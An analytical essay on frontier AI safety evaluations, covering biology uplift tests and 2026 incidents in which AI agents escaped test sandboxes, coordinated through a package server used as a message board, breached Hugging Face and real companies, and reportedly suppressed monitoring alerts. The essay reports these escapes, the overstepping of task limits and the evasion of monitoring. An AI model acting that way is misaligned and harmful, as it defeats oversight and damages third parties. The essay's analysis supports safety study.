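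When we use written questions to judge how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work, we assume that the questions resemble real laboratory problems and that the model works out the answers instead of looking them up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, shows how much the second assumption matters. In one test, models had to find the mistakes in 108 laboratory protocols. OpenAI had earlier reported that its model o3 scored 43%, just above the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs. After the company did more to remove answers that a model could have found online, o3's score fell, and every model scored below that median.

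Concluding that a model that does well on troubleshooting tests would help a novice succeed requires a different assumption, that the novice can describe what went wrong, tell a good answer from a bad one, and do by hand what the answer requires. Experts write the test questions in technical language, so a beginner who knows only that "the cells look odd" is asking the model a harder question than those on the test.

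For the last step, we have to assume that somebody with the skill wants to hurt people, can get the materials, can combine the separate procedures into one project, and is not stopped. Tests of a model provide little evidence about any of this, and reports of misuse provide slightly more. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording does not rule out legitimate research. The case also provides little evidence about novices, because the people involved were scientists.

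To show that a model is dangerous by this route, someone would need evidence for every step, but they could support a claim that it is safe by showing that just one step reliably fails. Developers had usually relied on the first step, arguing that the model did not know enough.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

That argument became difficult to make once models started to outscore specialists. The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for a newer model, 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions, so a model could outscore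 them and still get three out of four wrong. The report describes VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, which is narrower than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Before ChatGPT agent's release, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it by hand on 25 VCT questions: 15 that o3 usually failed and 10 that o3 always answered correctly. ChatGPT agent failed the 15 and answered the 10 correctly, which suggests that it was no better than o3 at this kind of question. Because SecureBio chose the questions based on o3's results, ChatGPT agent's score on them can't be compared with the experts' 21.1%.

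SecureBio also gave the agent a few questions from two unpublished tests that it had built in the same way as VCT. The product seems to have changed during testing, and the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code at length. It then scored below o3, an older model, probably because it did less work on each question rather than because it knew less biology. The scores alone would not show this difference.

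How models compare with experts also depends on the test and the experts chosen. OpenAI ran a separate set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, and every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%. On questions about know-how that people normally learn only by doing the work, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD scientists, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On the faulty protocols discussed earlier, the models scored below the median scientist. These results make it hard to argue that the models contained too little knowledge to be useful, but they don't show that a beginner could use that knowledge.

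### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. The threshold at issue in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy requires the stronger protections for a model that reaches a threshold. As Anthropic explained when it announced the decision, the policy also requires them for a model that the company has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The company therefore has to add the safeguards unless it can establish that the model lacks the capability, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

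The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold for added safeguards to be released without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and that some outside red-teamers thought it performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before. These findings removed the company's grounds for saying that Opus 4 wouldn't help a novice make a weapon, though they didn't prove that it would. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

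After the decision, Anthropic had to show that its protections would stop people from using Opus 4 for weapons work, whereas it had previously relied on its models being unable to do that work. The new protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included classifiers, which are separate language models that read prompts and answers and block those that look like weapons work. The company also monitored use, paid outsiders to find ways round the classifiers, and put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Outsiders and the company's own testers found a small number of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the protections, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes.

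Anthropic still made inability claims in two other cases. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections because the model's results "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and said it might withdraw Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent followed similar reasoning. A model meets the threshold for that rating if it can meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that this model could, but its earlier models had already been on the verge of doing so. Each new model improved only a little on the last, so a company that waited for one conclusive jump might never see it, even after several small gains had together taken a model past the threshold.

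The expert evidence was mixed. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They expected it to help people with laboratory experience most. They thought a less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. SecureBio's staff, by contrast, found that the agent's ability to gather and analyse many sources gave it some new capabilities that a malicious user would value. OpenAI added safeguards without waiting to settle the question. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong protections, even though nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5 in August.

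Acting on this little evidence can be rational. Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that its model has the skill. Safeguards that would prevent the harm are worth having if the harm would cost more than ten times as much as they do. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the "High" rating as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. But this reasoning assumes that the safeguards work. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to have the security controls its own rules require for a "High" model, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

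The decisions to add safeguards do not prove that the models were dangerous, because the rule was meant to apply before anyone had proof.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published nine months after the Opus 4 decision, directly tested whether models that can troubleshoot laboratory work help novices carry it out. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose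 their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show that the models didn't help. Two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a ratio of about 2.1, which also lies inside the interval. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of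 the odds, and would have missed even a tripling roughly a quarter of the time. Tests that find no scheming have the same weakness, though here the small numbers come from people failing at laboratory work.

The evidence of some benefit is also weak. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which just missed the usual standard of significance, though the difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The same model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers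 devised this analysis after the trial had produced too few successes for the planned one, so its result is better treated as a reasonable estimate to test again than as a finding.

How the participants used the models may be more informative than the averages. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. All of this fits the idea that experts can get more out of these models than beginners can, as OpenAI's seven specialists expected.

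The trial is quite relevant to Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. Participants could use that model among others, and 82% of them came from scientific or technical fields, much like the people described in Anthropic's threshold. But the trial can't show whether the precaution was necessary. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", and the trial doesn't rule out a 2.5-fold benefit, which would surely count. The threshold also covers obtaining and using a weapon, whereas the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each procedure separately.

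The result is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and the other models participants used were older or minor updates. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and future novices may be better at questioning them. Other developers may connect the models to tools that automate some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

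### Stein-Perlman's objection

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines the biology results for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's two Claude 4 models. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of its four tests and did well on the other, yet the company placed the model below its danger threshold without explaining why. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, and concluded that Gemini did not consistently help with the hardest stages. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on. Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but that doesn't show it was below the thresholds.

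He adds that the scores are probably too low, because the companies elicit their models' abilities poorly. In one of his examples, the score on a DeepMind test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. He also points out that Anthropic had called one of its biology tests saturated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but didn't mention this when it reported the same test for Claude 4. He wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds.

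The best reply starts with the novice trial, in which Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from models with very high scores. Stein-Perlman treats such scores as a sign that a model may be dangerous, but a company can believe that its model outscores experts on tests and still doubt that it would help an amateur. The judgement also draws on red-teaming and expert opinion, which can't be reduced to a single pass mark. Publishing the details is risky, because the most informative thing a company could say about its threat models is which part of making a weapon is hardest. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding them.

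This is a good answer to the suggestion that o3 or Sonnet 4 must have been dangerous, but it gives less support to the claim that they were safe. If high scores are weak evidence of what novices can do, a company that clears a high-scoring model needs other evidence, and the novice trial was not available when the companies made these decisions. The need to keep weapons information secret doesn't explain why the companies haven't stated their pass marks. A company could tell an outside reviewer in advance what result would change its mind, without publishing the questions.

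The objection is stronger against the decision to release Sonnet 4 without the safeguards than against the decision to add them to Opus 4. Anthropic needed only to show that it couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, and rising scores and alarmed red-teamers are enough for that. For Sonnet 4, it needed to show that the model was well short of the threshold, and Stein-Perlman is right that the published results don't show this.

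### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's newer rules set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, because a model could greatly help a team of experts long before it could replace the best of them.

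Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. It has since treated Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. VCT was among the CB-1 tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company thought the smaller Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but said it was uncertain. Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is again a decision about protection. It is a stronger position than "cannot rule out", but it doesn't mean anyone has watched a novice succeed.

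Anthropic still argues that its models lack the ability to reach CB-2, but with less confidence than before. In June it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to meet the threshold under its older wording. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, argues by comparison with Mythos 5.1. It says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying, so it could not replace scarce experts. This comparison saves work, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 as well.

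The most detailed evidence concerns Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to produce research plans. No plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overrated small variations on existing work as new discoveries and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. However, graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without its help. Nobody in the quoted results did the task without the model, so the participants' view is untested. The teams also had trouble with the software and tools around the model. Anthropic noted that these problems were not necessarily the model's fault, so a better-equipped team might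 have got more out of it.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold. But he asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision, and doubts that this method will catch, before release, a model that does cross it. Stein-Perlman made much the same complaint about an easier threshold.

While CB-1 protections stay in place, they also hinder biologists doing harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It still blocked work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about another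 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, with safeguards that Anthropic says are equally robust, but that Fable still refuses most biology research and passes those requests to Opus 5. Biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable, and Anthropic vets them first.

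## OpenAI's cyber tests and the breach of Hugging Face

In a test of hacking skill, the model attacks working software rather than writing an answer as it would in a biology test, so the test can do harm if an attack spreads beyond its target. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from such a test onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the test's answers.

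### Why safety rested on containment

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. When it disclosed the breach on July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, to measure the most the models could do. This is good elicitation, because testers learn little about a model's skill from a low score if it refused half the tasks. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

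These choices left the test's safety dependent almost entirely on one of the five claims that might reassure a hospital: "cannot reach", the claim that the agents had no path to anything they could damage. "Will not" depends partly on refusals and "will be stopped" on filters, and OpenAI had turned both down. It couldn't assume "cannot", because the test was meant to find out what the models could do. A rule against attacking other companies would have helped only if the models followed it.

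Monitoring that only alerts staff doesn't lower a model's score, so OpenAI could have kept it on while the refusals were off. But according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's closest monitoring focused on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and didn't cover every workload in which models used tools.

### What is known about the isolation

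Each test ran in its own container, a walled-off space on a shared machine, with separate controls on its network access. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, these controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations, and let staff see which model had done what on the network. The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package server, running a product called Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet. The company says this design balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

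There is little public evidence that anyone had tested the boundary. The Stack later described a July 1 talk on sandboxes by an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj. He favoured microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own operating-system kernel, because they are harder to break out of than containers. He warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of its machine, and he didn't claim that escape was impossible. A talk about design is weak evidence about the configuration in use. OpenAI did not require microVMs for every workload in this environment until July 20, which suggests that some had been running without them.

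OpenAI's technical report mentions existing security checks and red-teaming, but it gives no results from tests of this boundary before July and doesn't describe the attacker the boundary was meant to withstand. A proper containment finding would include the configuration, the attackers' ability and the date. There may have been private tests. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI, apparently in private, of a possible breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape.

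### The signs in May and June

On May 8 OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a way to do the task, and tried and failed to get out through the package server. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and over the following weeks agents came to use the server as a message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet through the server.

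In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages between agents and the forbidden internet access, both of which showed that the isolation had failed. The technical report doesn't record what the team concluded. The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July compromise. Everyone who kept relying on the sandbox was assuming that a colleague who saw it fail would tell them.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

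OpenAI has not said why staff let the run continue. Perhaps the behaviour looked normal for a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to probe and attack. But the package server was part of the test's infrastructure, not one of its targets. To let the run go on, staff had to assume that agents which had already gone outside their task would go no further. The agents kept their hold on the server for another week.

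### The repair and the restart

Late on July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the package server. Staff investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken full control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights and put a rebuilt server online. On July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The cyber tests resumed on July 7.

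The leaders of this response didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on June 27. Restarting the tests made sense only if the repair had made the boundary secure again. That required the staff to know everything important that the agents had done, which they didn't, and the agents to be unable to find another flaw in the same server, which nobody had tested.

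It failed within about a day. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on July 6. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the public internet by exploiting another previously unknown flaw in the server. They also set up a new message board. OpenAI's staff didn't know anything was wrong until July 19. The lack of alerts before then would have been reassuring only if the monitoring covered these runs well enough to detect an escape.

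### The breach and its disclosure

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they used login credentials that people had accidentally made public and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, with help from an open-weight model.

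Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. According to the technical report's timeline, the agents began using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and staff started to stop the ExploitGym runs almost three hours after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that the secrets included credentials for the sensors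 of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, exchanged information with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. It told the public the next day.

### Why the repair proved so little

OpenAI had designed its controls for weaker attackers than the agents it ran inside them. The research model that did most of the damage was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI trained it in the same weeks that agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The message board also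 let agents in separate runs share what they found, so the boundary had to withstand a group. A score for one agent working alone would have underestimated what the group could do.

OpenAI couldn't know beforehand how strong the sandbox had to be, because it was running the test to find out how capable the models were. Testers could remove the internet connection altogether. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to CNN that this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in to the network there (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). Testers could also raise the agents' reasoning budget in stages, checking the sandbox's boundary at each one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason, so early runs with small budgets might have given a milder warning.

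After July 5, OpenAI should have revised its estimate of the agents' abilities as well as the server's security. The agents had found a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the vendor knew about, and an attacker who can do that once can probably do it again. Blocking the flaw closed only one route. To justify a restart, OpenAI needed either a design with no such route or a new attack on the rebuilt server by something as capable as the models in the test.

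### What the escape revealed about ability

The ExploitGym scores from these runs are hard to interpret. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score 78%. These unsolved tasks also led to much of the misconduct. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

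Cheating distorts the scores in the other direction. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that most of the agents on the message board had already worked out the right flag from public code. The public version of the grader also checks that a model found the flag by exploiting the intended flaw, so the agents believed the flag alone was not enough and went on attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores, and a correct flag did not prove that an agent could do the task.

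The escape is much better evidence of ability than the score, because these agents found unknown flaws in real products and got past defences that people were maintaining. OpenAI concluded that the skills UK AISI had measured in simulated networks carry over to real ones. But nobody can calculate a success rate from one incident, and the result came from many agents with very large budgets and some leaked passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents had a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private data, mostly by building on what others had found.

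The incident also doesn't establish how often OpenAI's customers would see this behaviour. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that it ships with Codex, its coding product, and attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. This supports a "will not" claim for the product. It also means that a few sentences of instruction might have made the July test safer, although OpenAI would have had to check that they didn't lower the models' scores on the real tasks.

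### New monitoring and the replay

OpenAI announced its first large changes on August 18. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of untrusted code and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

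One of the new rules reverses the June 27 decision. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work.

The company then replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. In this replay, according to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

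This result shows that the new system can recognise the July incident and could have detected it early enough to matter. But it is one trial, and a monitor that misses half of all escapes would pass it half the time. It is also an easy trial if the developers already knew what the escape looked like. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour. It would be more informative to test the system on escapes its developers had never seen and to count its false alarms on ordinary work.

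Recorded agents also can't react to a monitor, whereas a live agent might hide its reasoning or interfere with the alerts. California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Finally, the replay ends with the alert, so it can't show that people would have made a better decision. In June the staff received an alert, correctly worked out what the agents were doing and let them carry on. The new rule makes a better decision more likely.

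### The escape of September 20

On September 20, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and, OpenAI believed, no live internet access. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network's filtering and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, as Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports.

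The first assumption was false and the second held. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to get from the escape to the breach, but a much faster attack would have been over by then. The incident is better evidence for the monitoring than the replay is, because nobody had seen this escape before. It also showed that the safety case needed another premise, that somebody would stop the run once the monitors detected a problem.

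*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient, which is clearly true of the network controls. This gap was a misconfiguration, so a careful inspection might have found it without an attack.

In July, OpenAI fixed the server and restarted the tests within two days. But in September, it permanently ended the affected run and paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system with further attacks. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, questioned whether the company would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this".

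By October 23 OpenAI was resuming its frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation, which OpenAI's own strongest models attacked on a large scale. The models' findings concerned escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and messages between tasks that OpenAI had tried to keep separate.

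This evidence comes from attackers about as capable as the models the boundary has to contain, and OpenAI lacked such evidence on July 7. The tests have to be repeated for each stronger model, and failed attacks may only show that the testers didn't elicit the attackers' full ability. After the breach, OpenAI advised against assuming that any single control is "fully robust". If several independent controls protect a system, a mistaken judgement about one of them is less likely to let a model out.

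### Poor engineering or a new kind of attacker

Several security specialists thought the July breach was fairly ordinary. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at the same Georgetown centre as Ji, attributed it to OpenAI "being maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told the same outlet that a test like this should run on machines with no internet connection. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents didn't need a live package server, because somebody outside the sandbox could have put the packages in a read-only folder. He added that nobody seemed to have been monitoring the environment.

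OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that led one another astray. It stresses that the flaws in the package server were previously unknown. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, Olson puts more weight on the trend that models are getting better at finding bugs in the sandboxes that contain them. She argues that sandboxes, like all software, have bugs.

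The critics are right about the design. OpenAI removed the package server from this environment on July 20 and later built offline ones, so the tests could evidently run without it, though more slowly. Keirstead was too harsh about the monitoring, since the technical report shows that alerts reached staff on June 27 and July 5. But the company misjudged those alerts, which makes the failure harder to excuse. OpenAI's phrase "rare combination" is also hard to reconcile with its own finding that similar behaviour had been growing during training. Olson's point would still hold with better engineering. A weakness that human attackers might have missed for years becomes urgent when many capable agents spend days looking for it.

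Zvi Mowshowitz would add that containment does not address why models misbehave. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, which discusses an earlier OpenAI model that got round its restrictions, he welcomes such controls as an extra layer of defence. But he complains that developers have come to expect models to misbehave and respond only when it causes trouble for a planned release.

### California's lawsuit

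California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, claiming that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

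Judging by the published timeline, the breach became more foreseeable with each date. An unknown flaw in another company's product was hard to predict in early May. By July 7, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, attack the package server and take control of it, even if no single person there knew all of this.

Bonta calls the breach one of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. The state wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. It also wants an order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging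 Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. As of November 17, no court had ruled on either claim.

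## A shared test environment that was not sealed

OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face. Other OpenAI models, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, broke into outside organisations in 2026 without having to escape their test environment, because it had an open connection to the internet. All four developers were customers of Irregular, a cybersecurity firm in Tel Aviv that builds and runs hacking tests.

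In a typical test, the model has to retrieve a hidden flag from a machine on a simulated company network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of these simulations before each release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their models' safeguards for this work, so safety depended on isolating the test environment, as in OpenAI's own test.

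The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. OpenAI needed a stronger boundary, while Irregular needed to put its planned boundary in place. Dan Lahav, the firm's chief executive, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Even a very weak model could have used the internet connection, because there were no working controls to get past.

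### Anthropic's search of its old runs

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cyber tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found some the same day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

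Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins, four of them at the same organisation. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs took place on connected machines, so we can't calculate from this how often Claude attacks real companies when it can.

In the most serious case, Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and broke in. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's network. An unreleased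 research model, unable to reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

By July 30, when it published these findings, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's automatic checks had removed the package, but nobody had traced it to a test. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Since intrusions could go unnoticed, the lack of complaints during those months was not evidence that the test environment was sealed.

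The review may not have found every incident. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The company had also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the original three.

### One fault or several

On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that a model had mistaken a real website for a fictional target with the same name, exploited a basic weakness and operated the site with credentials it had found.

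Meta confirmed its case on August 5. The News reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems.

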